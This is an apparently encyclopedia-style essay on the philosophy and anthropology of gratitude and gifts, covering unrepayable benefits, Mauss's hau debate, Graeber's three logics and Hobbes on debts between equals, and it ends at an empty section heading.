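# Gratitude, gifts and benefits that can never be repaid

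## What is gratitude, and when is a benefit impossible to repay?

Gratitude is the fitting response to someone who has given you a benefit. A benefit here is a good that one party intentionally provides to another for the other's sake, such as a meal for a sick neighbor or years of patient teaching. Philosophers have argued about gratitude since antiquity, and the Roman Stoic Seneca devoted a treatise to it, *On Benefits*, in the first century. People can often repay a benefit through reciprocity, the practice of returning good for good. A colleague reads a draft of yours, and next year you read one of hers. But people cannot repay an upbringing or a donated kidney in this way. Those who have received more than they can return may feel grateful, indebted (under an often unpleasant pressure to make a return) or humiliated, sometimes all at once.

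### Grateful to someone, or glad that something happened

The word "grateful" is used for two attitudes. "I am grateful to the stranger who pulled me out of the lake" relates a receiver, a benefactor and an act. "I am grateful that it did not rain on my wedding day" relates only a person and a welcome state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, a survey of the philosophical debate, reports an emerging consensus that only the three-part attitude is gratitude proper. The other is appreciation, which is gladness that something good has happened. Gratitude proper also seems to require goodwill towards the benefactor, since someone who shrugged on hearing that their rescuer had fallen on hard times would hardly count as grateful to her. Someone whose cancer goes into remission, by contrast, can appreciate the extra years without wishing anybody well because of them.

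Gratitude to someone and gratitude that something happened can each occur without the other. Lewis, in *Should you be grateful to nature?*, imagines an evil doctor who tries to poison a patient but accidentally injects a cure for the patient's disease. The patient is glad of the cure but owes the doctor nothing. Manela (2019), in *Does Gratitude to R for φ-ing Imply Gratitude that R φ-ed?* (φ stands for any act), describes the opposite case. Youssef urgently needs a rare book to finish a paper. His roommate Robert finds it at home, cannot reach him by phone, and spends an hour driving it to campus, where Youssef has already borrowed another copy. Youssef should be grateful to Robert, but he may also wish, for Robert's sake, that Robert had stayed at home.

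Not everyone accepts this ranking. McAleer (2012), in *Propositional Gratitude*, holds that being grateful *that* something is so is the more basic attitude, and connects it with humility. Part of the disagreement is about which attitude should be called gratitude. Whichever side is right, the distinction matters for repayment, because someone who is grateful that the weather is good has nobody to repay.

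### When does a receiver owe gratitude?

Most philosophers require that the benefactor be an agent, something that can act on purpose. McAleer's counterexample is a prospector who strikes gold and says he is grateful to the mountain. The usual reply is that he is treating the mountain as a person, or that he is simply glad. Bardsley (2013), in *Mother Nature and the Mother of All Virtues*, drops the requirement. On this view gratitude fits any source of a valuable and unearned benefit, so long as the benefit did not come from an accidental or regrettable feature of that source. Gratitude would not fit someone whose dropped $20 bill you find, since a habit of losing money is a regrettable feature, but it could fit an ecosystem. Lewis objects that nature lacks care. A stranger who stops to change your tire treats your trouble as a reason to act, which gives you a new reason to care how the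 stranger fares. Lewis's position is stronger, because care explains why gratitude attaches to a particular benefactor, while appreciation of nature and respect for its value seem to account for everything else Bardsley wants. The same test of whether the benefactor cares would apply to a company or a machine.

On the common view, the benefactor must also intend the receiver's good. The political philosopher A. John Simmons adds that the act must be voluntary, so a man who helps you only because someone is holding a gun to his head has earned no gratitude. Some philosophers infer from the requirement of intention that children owe their parents gratitude for their upbringing but not for their existence. They argue that to benefit someone is to make them better off than they were, and before conception there is no child to make better off.

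Patrick Fitzgerald rejects the requirement. He argues that the Dalai Lama might rightly be grateful to the Chinese government, whose persecution gave him the chance to grow in virtue. Manela answers that the Dalai Lama should appreciate the opportunity but owes the government no thanks. Bardsley's gentler example is Christabel Bielenberg, who had gone to a Nazi headquarters to plead for her husband's life and saw a prisoner stay calm and courteous under ill-treatment. She tried to show him how "humbly grateful" she was, though he had done nothing for her sake and may not have noticed her. The case is moving, but Bielenberg's own words are "grateful I was that a human being could behave with such dignity". Being grateful "that" something happened, rather than "to" someone, is how we express appreciation, and hers is mixed with a good deal of admiration.

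Simmons and Roslyn Weiss hold that gratitude requires the benefactor to bear some cost, sacrifice or risk. But a swimmer whom a passer-by saves from drowning with hardly any effort would probably still feel profound gratitude. The condition would also exclude gratitude to an omnipotent god, who gives up little or nothing by giving. Its defenders can reply that every benefactor forgoes the chance to benefit somebody else, but then every act has a cost and the condition excludes nothing. *The Elements of Gratitude* (Loria, Lieberman and Pedersen, 2024) lists the need for a cost among psychology's open questions about the emotion. It seems more promising to say that cost increases the gratitude a receiver owes, a role that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests all these conditions can play. Mere goodwill calls for goodwill in return, while a great sacrifice may call for a readiness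 to make a similar one.

Whether a person owes gratitude may also depend on whether they wanted the benefit. If a suitor serenades a painfully shy girl in the school cafeteria and she suffers through it, Bardsley thinks she does no wrong by feeling no gratitude, however real his devotion. Simmons likewise holds that people owe nothing for benefits forced on them, unless they are drunk, ill or ignorant of the facts and would otherwise want the benefit. Terrance McConnell, whose 1993 book is also called *Gratitude*, disagrees that the receiver must want the benefit. He argues that a young woman who accepts an offer of college tuition owes the donor gratitude even if she does not want to go to college. Simmons and McConnell also disagree about a son whose once-abusive father pays for his education. Simmons thinks the son owes nothing if he does not want the money to come from his father. McConnell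 replies that gratitude may be hard to feel in such a case but still be due, especially if the son takes the money.

On most accounts, an attempt to help can call for gratitude even if it fails, as Robert's wasted drive suggests. Philosophers also dispute whether a person can owe gratitude for something they had a right to. *Gratitude for What We Are Owed* (Segal, 2025) argues that a person sometimes can.

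### The grateful response and its failures

Gratitude involves more than feeling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into four elements, beginning with belief. A grateful person believes that someone has acted for their good, and usually also believes something about the benefactor, such as that she is brave or that she cares. The belief has to last. Seneca called the receiver who forgets a benefit the most ungrateful of all, perhaps because remembering is the easiest part of gratitude.

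The central feeling in gratitude is goodwill, a tendency to be pleased when things go well for the benefactor and upset when they go badly. It is less clear whether gratitude must be pleasant. Roberts and Telech (2019), in *The Moral Psychology of Gratitude*, describe it as a joyful attitude, and report the suggestion that people who find it disagreeable may be feeling something else, such as discomfort at being in someone's debt. An example from Manela is hard to reconcile with this view. Yakov's hand is caught in a factory machine. His coworker Ruth can free it only by putting in both of her own hands, and she does so knowing that she will lose them. Yakov owes Ruth immense gratitude, and much of what he feels will be grief.

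Thanks are the third element. They normally express beliefs and feelings the speaker already has, though the ethicist Paul Camenisch suggests that "thank you" can also work like a promise to develop them. Some philosophers think words take too little effort to express gratitude adequately for a very great benefit, and that only a favor or present that visibly required sacrifice will do so.

The last element of gratitude is a readiness to act for the benefactor's good. A successful businessman might discover that a competitor he is driving out of business once made a great sacrifice for him. If he is grateful, he will hesitate, and perhaps keep his products out of her region, though he would owe a stranger no such restraint. Receivers usually have wide latitude over when and how to return a favor. A return that comes too fast or matches the gift too exactly can look like payment, and so like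 a refusal of the gift. A person who would do a benefactor a good turn only if the benefactor found out about it also falls short of gratitude. Since this element is a readiness to act, someone who never has the chance or the means to do so can still be fully grateful.

Ingratitude is a lack of any of these elements where the receiver owes them. People can be ungrateful because they forget the benefit, feel no warmth toward the benefactor, are too proud to say thank you or are too lazy to help. Manela distinguishes having too little of an element from having its opposite, as when a receiver comes to resent a benefactor out of envy of her goodness. Overgratitude is also a failing, and means more gratitude than the benefit calls for. Claudia Card sees it as a possible sign of servility, or a lack of self-respect. An example would be an employee who feels bound for life to a manager because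 the wages arrived on time. An extravagant thank-you present need not be servile if the giver can afford it and has not overrated the favor.

### Gift, loan, payment and charity

In Bardsley's example, a grandmother either gives her grandson twenty dollars for his birthday or pays him twenty dollars as an agreed fee for work in the garden. If it is payment, he may demand the money once he has done the work, just as she may demand the work. If it is a birthday gift, he would be wrong to demand it even though he expects it, and she may demand nothing in exchange. Had she lent him the money, she could demand it back, and once he repaid it he would be "free and clear", as Seneca says of the financial debtor. Charity is a gift made because the receiver is in need. Charitable givers have no more right to a return than other givers, though they often ask for evidence of need first or set conditions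 on how the receiver uses the money.

A gift may still leave the receiver with a debt of gratitude, but the benefactor has no right to demand repayment. Roberts and Telech trace this to generosity, which is giving without requiring a return, so a generous giver who then demands repayment is inconsistent as well as boorish. McConnell (2023) reports Christopher Wellman's argument that third parties should not interfere with an ungrateful person either, and that enforcing such debts by law would be plainly inappropriate. Wellman concludes that gratitude is not a duty. Manela thinks it can be, and that a benefactor has standing to reproach an egregiously ungrateful receiver, though not to demand anything. Roberts and Telech doubt that a benefactor has even the standing to reproach, unless the benefactor is also a parent or some other moral teacher.

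Whether a benefit is a gift depends on the terms on which it is given, so the giver can spoil it. Weiss argues that a benefit given so that the giver can demand a return later is really a loan, and that a later demand can also turn a genuine gift into a loan. A receiver who cannot match the benefit then has a loan they can never repay.

### Five kinds of unrepayable benefit

A benefit is impossible to repay when the receiver can never make an equivalent return. Such a return must be as large as the benefit, be within the receiver's means, reach the benefactor, and do the benefactor some good. On a stricter view, it must also be as unprompted as the original act. A benefit is unrepayable if even one of these requirements can never be met.

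A benefit may be too large to repay. Even if Yakov looks after Ruth for the rest of her life, she will still have no hands. The size of a benefit is also not always clear at the start. In *Gratitude's Fitting Growth*, Telech (2026) describes Tim, who gets a flute from his aunt at eleven but ignores it until he is seventeen. By his mid-thirties he is a world-renowned player and has found his calling. He is now far more grateful than when he hugged her as a boy, and Telech argues that this is fitting because his success fulfils the hopes she had when she gave him the flute. It would be odd for another nephew to feel the same because he had traded his flute for a watch, met his future wife when she admired the watch, and won the lottery with her. So a modest present can become impossible to repay, but not through luck alone.

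A benefit may be impossible to repay because the receiver has too little. For example, a couple may take in a refugee family that has arrived with nothing and house them through the winter. The lodging has a measurable cost that most households could repay over time, but this family cannot. That may change if the parents find work, so the benefit is strictly unrepayable only if the poverty or incapacity lasts.

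A benefit can be impossible to repay because the giver needs nothing. Suppose a very rich woman pays for a student to go through medical school. Twenty years later the student, now a surgeon, could return every dollar without making any difference to the woman's life. An omnipotent god would need nothing at all, but human givers rarely reach that point, because they also have an interest in being recognized and in knowing that their help achieved its purpose. A letter from the surgeon about her patients may therefore benefit the woman even though a check would not, although few would consider the letter equivalent to the fees.

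A benefit may be impossible to repay because the giver is dead or unknown. Bardsley mentions a hiker who finds a good walking stick that someone left at the trailhead for the next person. Telech observes that such people may wish they could give thanks, or may thank a stand-in. That doesn't settle whether the stand-in is owed any thanks. Much of what anyone has, including language, comes from a long line of forgotten people. Robert Nozick, in a passage quoted by the Theopolis Institute, denied that this leaves the living with a "general floating debt" for their society to collect.

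A benefit may also be impossible to repay because the giver acted first. A woman brings soup to a new neighbor who has the flu, and a month later, when the woman is ill, the neighbor brings her soup that is just as good. The second gift equals the first, but it was given in response. This asymmetry led Kant to hold, in his lectures on ethics, that no one can ever fully discharge a duty of gratitude. Unlike the other obstacles, this one applies to every benefit, however small. If it is enough by itself to prevent repayment, nobody has ever repaid anything, yet most people would say that the two neighbors are even.

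One person often faces several obstacles to repayment. A man whose mother raised him alone while working two jobs received more than he could match, had nothing to give as a child, and may not have money until after she has died. Earning more sooner would have removed one obstacle, and her living longer would have removed another, but she would still have been the one who gave first.

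## Why do gifts call for a return?

The neighbor who took soup to the woman next door had signed no contract, and the woman had no right to demand anything from her. Yet most people in the neighbor's place would feel that they ought to give something in return. In a 1925 essay known in English as *The Gift* (Mauss, 1966), the French sociologist Marcel Mauss asked where that feeling comes from. Most anthropologists who have since written about gifts have built on the essay or attacked it.

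### Mauss's question and the three obligations

Mauss wanted to know how people made binding agreements before they had sales at a fixed price. He worked in Paris from other people's reports on Polynesia, Melanesia and the northwest coast of America, and from the old laws of Rome, India and the Germanic peoples. He concluded that people made these agreements largely through gifts, which looked voluntary but which custom obliged them to make and repay. He therefore asked what rule makes people repay a gift, and what force "in the thing given" compels the receiver to do so. Thompson (1987), in *The Hau of the Gift in Its Cultural Context*, points out that in asking the second question, Mauss assumed that the force lies in the object.

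Mauss was less cynical than he can sound in English. Parry (1986), in *The Gift, the Indian Gift and the 'Indian Gift'*, shows that the standard English translation turned Mauss's opening page into a claim that generosity is merely a cover for self-interest. In the French, Mauss describes gifts as free and constrained at the same time. The interest at stake was also rarely one person's, since the parties were usually clans, tribes or families acting through their chiefs. They exchanged feasts, dances, rituals, military help and marriage partners as well as goods. Mauss called such exchanges "total" social phenomena, or total social facts, because they are religious, legal, moral and economic all at once. A modern wedding is a rough example. It is a contract, a party and often a religious rite, and someone who studied only the price of the presents would miss most of it.

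Mauss distinguished the obligations to give, to receive and to return gifts. Refusing to give, or failing to invite someone, amounted to a declaration of war. In a story of the Tsimshian, a people of British Columbia, a chief's grandson, Little Otter, goes fishing in the shape of an otter. The chief serves the catch to his neighbors at a feast and asks them not to harm the boy. But he has failed to invite one tribe, and its men meet an otter at sea and kill it. Refusing a gift was as hostile as withholding one. The Dayaks of Borneo felt bound to join any meal they came upon or had seen someone preparing. In the potlatch, the competitive feasting of the northwest American coast, a man who turned down a gift showed that he was afraid of having to repay it.

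Economic need cannot be the whole reason for these obligations. In the Andaman Islands, the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown found that every family could supply all its own tools and weapons. People still exchanged presents, tried to outdo one another in generosity, and were not free to refuse a present. Radcliffe-Brown concluded that the exchanges were meant to produce "a friendly feeling" and had failed if they did not.

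### Armshells and necklaces

Mauss's fullest example is the kula, which the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922) after living in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Chiefs sail between the islands to exchange two kinds of valuables, polished armshells and necklaces of red shell. The armshells travel around a ring of islands in one direction and the necklaces in the other, always between established partners.

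An exchange begins with an opening gift, the *vaga*. A man who wants one may try to win over its owner with smaller presents, which the owner can refuse. Once he has accepted the *vaga*, he must return an equivalent gift, the *yotile* or clinching gift. If he has nothing good enough, he can offer a lesser gift, a *basi*, to keep his partner patient. The islanders compare these gifts to teeth, saying that the clinching gift bites right through while the *basi* only pierces the skin. On the grandest expeditions the visitors bring nothing to exchange, and they repay the gifts they receive when they are the hosts the following year.

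Kula partners take care to keep their exchanges apart from trade. The giver throws his gift at his partner's feet and apologizes for offering mere leftovers. Haggling belongs to *gimwali*, the ordinary barter that goes on during the same voyages, and it is an insult to say that a man conducts his kula like *gimwali*. No one keeps a valuable for good. Its holder may gaze at it for hours or lay it on a sick man's chest, but if he keeps it too long, people call him "slow" or "hard". Mauss thought this kind of ownership combined features of property, a loan and a trust. The return gift does not permanently settle what the partners owe each other, because they will exchange again.

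People in the kula make returns with great care, but the practice alone does not show why. Mauss admitted that he knew little about what happened to a defaulter. The defaulter's partner might seize something by force, use magic or show resentment, but Mauss could not tell whether the defaulter also lost rank. Malinowski gave a more practical explanation in *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926). He argued that islanders keep up the chain of gifts because it benefits both sides, and because breaking it would do too much harm to their interests and vanity. He had earlier accepted that some gifts within the family were "pure", but he now held that even the services between a man and his wife and children balance in the long run.

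### The spirit of the thing given

Mauss believed that the force that compels people to repay gifts was the Māori *hau*, a word with many senses that he translated as "spirit". Tāmati Ranapiri, a Māori scholar, wrote about the *hau* to the ethnographer Elsdon Best in the 1890s. In Ranapiri's example, you give me a valuable, a *taonga*, without our agreeing on a price, and I give it to someone else. Much later, that person decides to give me something in return. His gift is the *hau* of your valuable, and I must hand it over to you, whether it is good or bad. If I kept it, I might fall ill or die.

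Mauss took this to mean that a gift is never quite separate from its giver. The *hau* of your *taonga* follows it from hand to hand, seeking to return to you and to the land it came from. It obliges the third person to give me something, and obliges me to pass that on to you. Mauss wrote that "to give something is to give a part of oneself", and that keeping part of another person is dangerous. The only point he found obscure in Ranapiri's account was the presence of the third person.

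Sahlins (1972), in *The Spirit of the Gift*, set out the case against this reading and proposed another. Raymond Firth, who had studied the Māori economy, raised the most detailed objections. He found nothing in Ranapiri's words about a *hau* that longs to go home. He argued that when someone failed to repay, the injured party had to act, normally through witchcraft and with a priest's help. He also thought Mauss had confused the *hau* of persons, forests and valuables, which Māori distinguished. Firth accepted that people feared harm sent through the *hau*, but he thought they repaid gifts mainly to continue useful relations and to maintain their prestige and power.

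Social reasons of this kind probably explain most returns between people who will meet again, but they hardly applied to a kindness that Firth himself received. Parry retells Firth's story of traveling to the remote island of Tikopia as the guest of a bishop. On the way, the bishop read Malinowski's new book and argued that Melanesians, like other people, did many things for others without thought of return. Firth could not repay the bishop's hospitality, and both men knew they were unlikely to meet again. On the beach the bishop shook his hand, said gruffly "No reciprocity!" and walked off. Firth had no useful relationship to protect, but he was still telling the story in print in 1973.

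Claude Lévi-Strauss, the French anthropologist who founded structuralism, objected that Mauss had let himself be "mystified by the native". He argued that the *hau* was how Māori explained a necessity they were not conscious of, so it could not be the real cause. For Lévi-Strauss, the basic fact is exchange. Mauss had broken it into separate acts of giving, receiving and returning, and then needed the *hau* as a "mystic cement" to join them. The return need not come from the receiver. In some of the marriage systems Lévi-Strauss studied, a group gives brides to one group, trusting that it will receive brides from another. This usefully corrects the idea that every gift is a matter between two people. But if exchange is the basic unit, a gift that nobody ever returns can only be part of an unfinished exchange, which many parents would find an odd way to describe bringing up a child.

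Sahlins explained why Ranapiri's example includes a third person. Two people would have been enough to show that a spirit in the gift forces a return, but Ranapiri needed a third to show that the gift had produced a gain. On this reading, the *hau* of a gift is its yield, and the rule is that "one man's gift should not be another man's capital". Sahlins noticed that Ranapiri had offered the example to explain a ceremony. Priests place in the forest an object that holds its power of increase, the birds multiply, and the hunters give some of their catch back to the priests. Similarly, when Best commissioned a flax cape, a soldier tried to buy it from the weaver, but she refused for fear of *hau whitia*, or "averted *hau*", because she would have been keeping a gain that was due to Best.

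Sahlins's account explains Ranapiri's example better than Mauss's does, but reading *hau* as "yield" is too simple. Thompson objects that hunters gave back only a small portion of the birds, when on that reading they should have handed over the whole increase. He argues that no single idea made Māori repay gifts. They also had the principle of *utu*, or recompense, which called for a return of at least equal value, and a generous return added to a person's standing. When the return came late, it was often larger than the gift. Sahlins concluded that *hau* was a general principle of productiveness, which Māori had no need to label spiritual or material.

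Scholars who have returned to Ranapiri's original letters find them less puzzling. Stewart (2017), in *The 'Hau' of Research*, reports that the letters are not mysterious on a common-sense Māori reading. According to *Ko te hau tēnā o tō taonga…*, an article in the *Journal of the Polynesian Society*, Best mistranslated Ranapiri and reduced Māori metaphysics to a secular explanation. The article *Hau* argues that the long debate over gifts has also separated the word *hau* from the Māori philosophy in which it means a life force.

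Mauss's larger theory does not depend on one letter. Sahlins found a second answer in the essay, that gifts make peace. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape a war of all against all by giving up their private force to a state. By contrast, groups that exchange gifts keep their weapons but have a reason not to use them. Peacemaking accounts for the duties to give and to receive, which the *hau* leaves unexplained. Parry replies that the two answers belong together, because in Mauss's view gifts can make peace only if people believe that things contain something of their owners. Mauss found the same idea in old Germanic law, where a debtor handed over a personal object as a pledge and so put himself in his creditor's power.

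Parry also explains why Mauss says so little about benefits that nobody can repay. Mauss was looking for the origins of the modern contract, so he concentrated on gifts that people returned. The peace-making theory is similarly limited, because it fits clans of roughly equal strength that have reason to fear each other and can each offer something.

### Does delay make a gift look free?

Mauss observed that repaying a gift takes time. A guest cannot repay a dinner on the spot, so giving always involves a kind of credit. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had done fieldwork among the Kabyle of Algeria, made this interval the center of his account in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972). He argued that Lévi-Strauss saw exchange as an outsider sees it afterwards, when gift and return seem to cancel out, while the people involved experience it one step at a time. The giver cannot be sure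 of a return, and by the time it comes the original gift is well in the past, so each act can feel generous. A good return comes late and differs from the original gift, because an instant and identical one would look like a refusal. Bourdieu thought both sides half know that they are in a cycle of exchange and tacitly agree to overlook it, which he called misrecognition.

Delay cannot be what makes a gift look free, even though gifts are often returned after a delay. The kula partner waits a year, and Ranapiri mentions that "a long time passes". But a mortgage may run for thirty years and people still see it as a loan, while two sisters who exchange presents a minute apart on Christmas morning do not usually feel that they have made a trade.

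A case from Nigeria suggests that the size of the return can matter more than its timing. *On the Moral Grounds of Economic Relations* (Graeber, 2010) retells Laura Bohannan's account of arriving among the Tiv, whose women brought her small gifts such as two ears of corn or a handful of peanuts. Two neighbors told her that she had to give something back. She could even give money for eggs after a decent interval, as long as it was not exactly what they had cost. An exact equivalent would suggest that she wanted to end the relationship. Tiv women might walk for miles to return a handful of okra, because being slightly in debt to one another gave them a reason to keep visiting.

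Waiting to return a gift seems to be one of several ways people show that nobody is collecting a debt. Often that is true, because a giver, unlike a lender, has no right to collect. In that respect the gift is free, even if everyone expects something in return. Bourdieu's suspicion applies better to givers who do intend to collect. He thought that a person who could not make a return might remain in a giver's power for years.

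### Is a recognized gift still a gift?

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida argued in *Given Time* (1991) that a true gift would have to be free of any return or debt. He complained that Mauss's monumental *The Gift* "speaks of everything but the gift", because it deals with contracts, exchange and countergifts. In his view, a return begins as soon as anyone recognizes the gift. The receiver gives back at least acknowledgment, and givers reward themselves with the thought of their generosity. A gift could therefore remain a gift only if neither of them were aware of it. Yet if nobody is aware of giving, nobody seems to have given anything, so the conditions that make a gift possible also make it impossible. Derrida did not conclude that people should stop giving. He thought they could still want and think about a gift that could never simply take place.

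The argument has some force against givers whose real aim is admiration. Anonymous donors, such as someone who secretly leaves a present in a poor family's house at night, partly meet Derrida's standard, though they still know what they have done. But he counts every response as a return. If a woman cooks a meal for a sick neighbor for the neighbor's sake, neither the neighbor's thanks nor her own pleasure changes why she cooked it. She is pleased that the neighbor is eating only because she wanted the neighbor to eat.

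Benefits that can never be repaid show the difficulty. Yakov's coworker Ruth lost both her hands to free one of his, and he will certainly recognize what she did. If recognition were a return in the ordinary sense, he would have begun to repay her simply by understanding what had happened. A defender of Derrida could reply that recognition can draw a gift into exchange without equaling it. But then "exchange" covers any case where people notice each other's kindness, and the claim that there are no pure gifts becomes much less surprising.

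Parry's history suggests where Derrida's demanding standard comes from. In the societies Mauss described, people did not separate generosity from self-interest the way modern Europeans do. As buying and selling became purely self-interested, people began to think that a real gift should involve no self-interest at all. Parry also connects this ideal with the world religions, some of which, including Hinduism, teach that certain gifts must bring no return in this world. Derrida's definition is therefore one conception of giving among several, though its late origin does not make it wrong.

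### Gouldner's two norms

In "The Norm of Reciprocity" (1960), the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued that the pressure to return a gift comes from a moral rule found in almost every society. At a minimum, the rule requires people to help those who have helped them and not to injure them. He suspected that it was as universal as the taboo on incest. The rule gives strangers some confidence to go first, since whoever receives help will feel bound to return it. It also protects the giver from injury by the recipient until the return is made. Because the return need only be roughly equivalent, the two sides may never be certain who owes whom, which gives both a reason to stay on good terms.

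The belief that one should make a return explains more than Firth's sanctions do, even if it may seem to restate Mauss's question. Someone who has taken the rule to heart will follow it even when there is no reputation to protect. The rule is also less harsh than it looks on people who cannot repay, because a man who has nothing can refrain from injuring his benefactor even though he may be unable to help her.

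Gouldner saw that reciprocity could not be the only rule, because a society that relied on it alone would have no reason to look after small children and people with severe disabilities, who may be unable to give equivalent help. In a later essay, "The Importance of Something for Nothing" (1973), he described a separate norm of beneficence, under which people should help others because they need it, whatever those others have done or can do in return. Beneficence can also start an exchange when neither side would otherwise risk going first, or restart one that has broken down. Gouldner noticed the paradox that a gift with no strings attached may make people more eager to give something back than any other gift. The bishop's "No reciprocity!" may have had this effect on Firth. But a person who gives in order to get a larger return is not practising beneficence, because the gift then has a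 string attached.

### Three logics under one name

Graeber goes further than Gouldner and denies that "the gift" is one kind of thing. He thinks people call everything that does not involve payment a gift, and then look for a single principle behind it. He distinguishes three principles: communism, exchange and hierarchy. All three exist in every society, but only exchange works by reciprocity.

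Graeber uses "communism" to mean any dealing in which people give according to their abilities and receive according to their needs, whoever owns the property. A plumber who asks a coworker for a wrench does not expect to be asked for something in return, and no one who pulls a child off a railway track sends the parents a bill. People who share in this way think it offensive, or just strange, to keep accounts, and they treat the relationship as if it would last forever. That makes it hard to turn sharing into exchange. Māori tell of a glutton who kept asking fishermen for the best of their catch. They could not refuse a direct request for food, and apparently could not ask him to pay for it either, so they handed it over until one day they had had enough and killed him.

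When people exchange things, each side tries to give about as much as it receives, and either can walk away once they are even. This assumes the two are equals. Graeber imagines a free-market economist whom a colleague has taken out to an expensive dinner. The economist feels uncomfortable until he has returned the invitation, and may pick somewhere more expensive. If Bill Gates had paid, the economist would probably conclude that he had got something for nothing and not return the invitation.

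In a hierarchy, a gift sets a precedent for further gifts. A panhandler who meets someone who gave him coins last week is more likely to hope for more than to return the money. The same applies to gifts to superiors. According to Xenophon, the provinces of the early Persian Empire competed to send the king their finest products, and before long he expected them every year as tribute. Lords and peasants likewise argue about what people paid last year. Graeber doubts that they ever work out whether the peasants' food matches the lords' protection in value, even if they say they are exchanging one for the other.

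Critics might say that sharing by need is only exchange over a longer period, and one of Graeber's own examples gives them some support. When the explorer Peter Freuchen thanked an Inuit hunter in Greenland for a large amount of walrus meat, the hunter objected, "What I get today you may get tomorrow." That sounds much like insurance. But people who shared meat only as insurance would have no reason to feed a man too disabled ever to hunt, whereas people who shared by need would feed him as a matter of course. Graeber seems right that people share by need often enough for it to count as a separate principle, although a family may act from both motives without being able to tell them apart.

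A gift that can never be repaid cannot complete an exchange, because the two sides never become even. It has to follow the logic of either hierarchy or sharing according to need, and its size does not determine which. If the parties have been trading gifts as equals, a gift that one of them can never match turns the relationship into a hierarchy. Graeber calls this the heroic gift. If they share according to need, the same gift need not create a debt or a difference in rank. The rich woman who pays for a student's medical training could have either relationship with him. If she expects deference at every visit and he comes to rely on her for his next expense, they are in a hierarchy. If she pays because she can and he cannot, and he would do the same in her place, they are sharing by need. As a surgeon he might then treat patients who have no money, without thinking of it as paying her back.

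Graeber warns that sharing can turn into hierarchy when one side has all the ability and the other has all the need. The Inuit hunter was guarding against this when he refused Freuchen's thanks and told him that "by gifts one makes slaves and by whips one makes dogs." Thanking him implied that he might have kept the meat, which would have made it a favor rather than a share.

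## How does a gift that cannot be returned lower the receiver?

The Inuit hunter told Freuchen that gifts make slaves but did not explain how. A receiver might lose standing with other people, self-respect, or the freedom to act without consulting the giver. People can suffer one of these losses without the others, which is partly why accounts of the harm disagree. Aristotle described a man determined to avoid all three.

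### The man who is ashamed to receive

In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes the great-souled man, who thinks himself worthy of great honor and is right about it. He gives readily but is ashamed to receive, because giving is the mark of a superior and receiving the mark of an inferior. If he does accept something, he returns more than he got. Suppose a neighbor gives him fifty sacks of grain after a bad harvest. Returning fifty would make the two men even, so he sends eighty to put the neighbor in his debt.

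Aristotle's great-souled man remembers the services he has done and forgets the ones he has received. He likes to be reminded of what he has given and dislikes being reminded of what he has been given, so people who want his help do better to mention what he has done for them. Aristotle's examples are the sea goddess Thetis, who asked Zeus for help without listing what she had done for him, and the Spartans, who reminded the Athenians only of what Athens had done for Sparta. Seneca would have called this forgetfulness a vice, since he thought forgetting a benefit was the worst kind of ingratitude. He also denied that there is any shame in having a benefactor whose generosity one cannot match.

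Aristotle did not think every unrepayable benefit shameful. In a passage from Book 9, which First Things' *Aristotelian gratitude* prints next to the portrait of the great-souled man, he considers what students owe to those who taught them philosophy. He says that money cannot measure the teaching and no honor would balance it, but that it is perhaps enough for students to give what they can, as people do with the gods and their parents. He does not mention shame here, probably because students, children and worshippers, unlike the great-souled man, are not trying to rank above their benefactors.

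### Hobbes on debts between equals

In *Of the Difference of Manners*, chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes writes that receiving more than we can hope to repay from someone "to whom we think ourselves equal" disposes us to "counterfeit love; but really secret hatred". The receiver need only *think* himself the giver's equal, and the debt can be any size, as long as he has no hope of repaying it. The love is counterfeit because good manners require a show of thanks, so onlookers may notice nothing wrong.

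Hobbes compares this receiver to a "desperate", or hopeless, debtor who avoids his creditor and silently wishes him somewhere he "might never see him more", presumably the grave. Hobbes argues that benefits oblige and that obligation is "thraldom", or bondage. An obligation the receiver can never discharge is therefore bondage for life, and bondage to an equal is hateful. On this account, the receiver hates his position and the person who put him there, even if the giver never gloats or asks for anything.

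By contrast, Hobbes says that a benefit from an acknowledged superior inclines the receiver to love the giver, for two reasons. The first is that the obligation is "no new depression", because the receiver already stood below the giver and is not lowered further. The second is that "cheerful acceptation", which people call gratitude, honors the giver so much that it generally counts as repayment. For Hobbes, to honor people is to show that one rates their power highly, so a tenant with no money still gives his lord something of value by thanking him warmly.

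Hobbes thinks that benefits from an equal or an inferior also lead to love, as long as the receiver has some hope of repaying them. Each side expects to help the other, and they compete over who can do more, which Hobbes calls "the most noble and profitable contention possible". The winner enjoys winning, and the loser gets his revenge by admitting defeat. Hobbes does not discuss an unrepayable benefit from an inferior, such as when a stable boy saves a lord's life, but if he is right about equals, this should be worse for the receiver than an unrepayable benefit from an equal.

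In the next paragraph, Hobbes says that people who have done someone more harm than they can make up for tend to hate the victim, because they must expect either revenge or forgiveness, and both are hateful. Their hatred of forgiveness makes sense because it is another benefit the receiver cannot repay.

The humiliation therefore depends on the receiver's claim to equality as well as on the gift. Suppose a duke pays off the gambling debts of his steward and of an old school friend, the ruined heir to another dukedom. The sums are the same, and neither man can ever repay him. The steward may always speak of the gift fondly, while the friend starts crossing the street to avoid the duke. Thanks would make up for the gift only by honoring the duke as the greater man, which the friend refuses to do. If this is right, such gifts should have become more humiliating as belief in human equality spread,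 because fewer receivers now acknowledge anyone as their superior.

Hobbes overstates his case when he treats obligation as bondage. A benefactor has no right to demand repayment, so a debt of gratitude binds people less than a loan does, and far less than slavery. A benefit from an equal that can't be repaid also need not produce hatred. A woman who gets a kidney from her sister can never give her anything comparable, but most women in that position do not come to hate their sisters. Hobbes's chapter is about people who have a "restless desire of power after power" and compete for riches and praise, and his account fits such rivals much better than it fits people who share according to need. Psychologists have since run experiments on how people react to help they cannot return.

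A lack of resentment is poor evidence that a gift has left the receiver free. The steward's affection for the duke shows only that the gift has not lowered him any further. He may love the duke because he has never imagined being anything but a servant, and Claudia Card would suspect servility if he thought he owed the duke obedience in return for the gift.

### Contests that the larger gift wins

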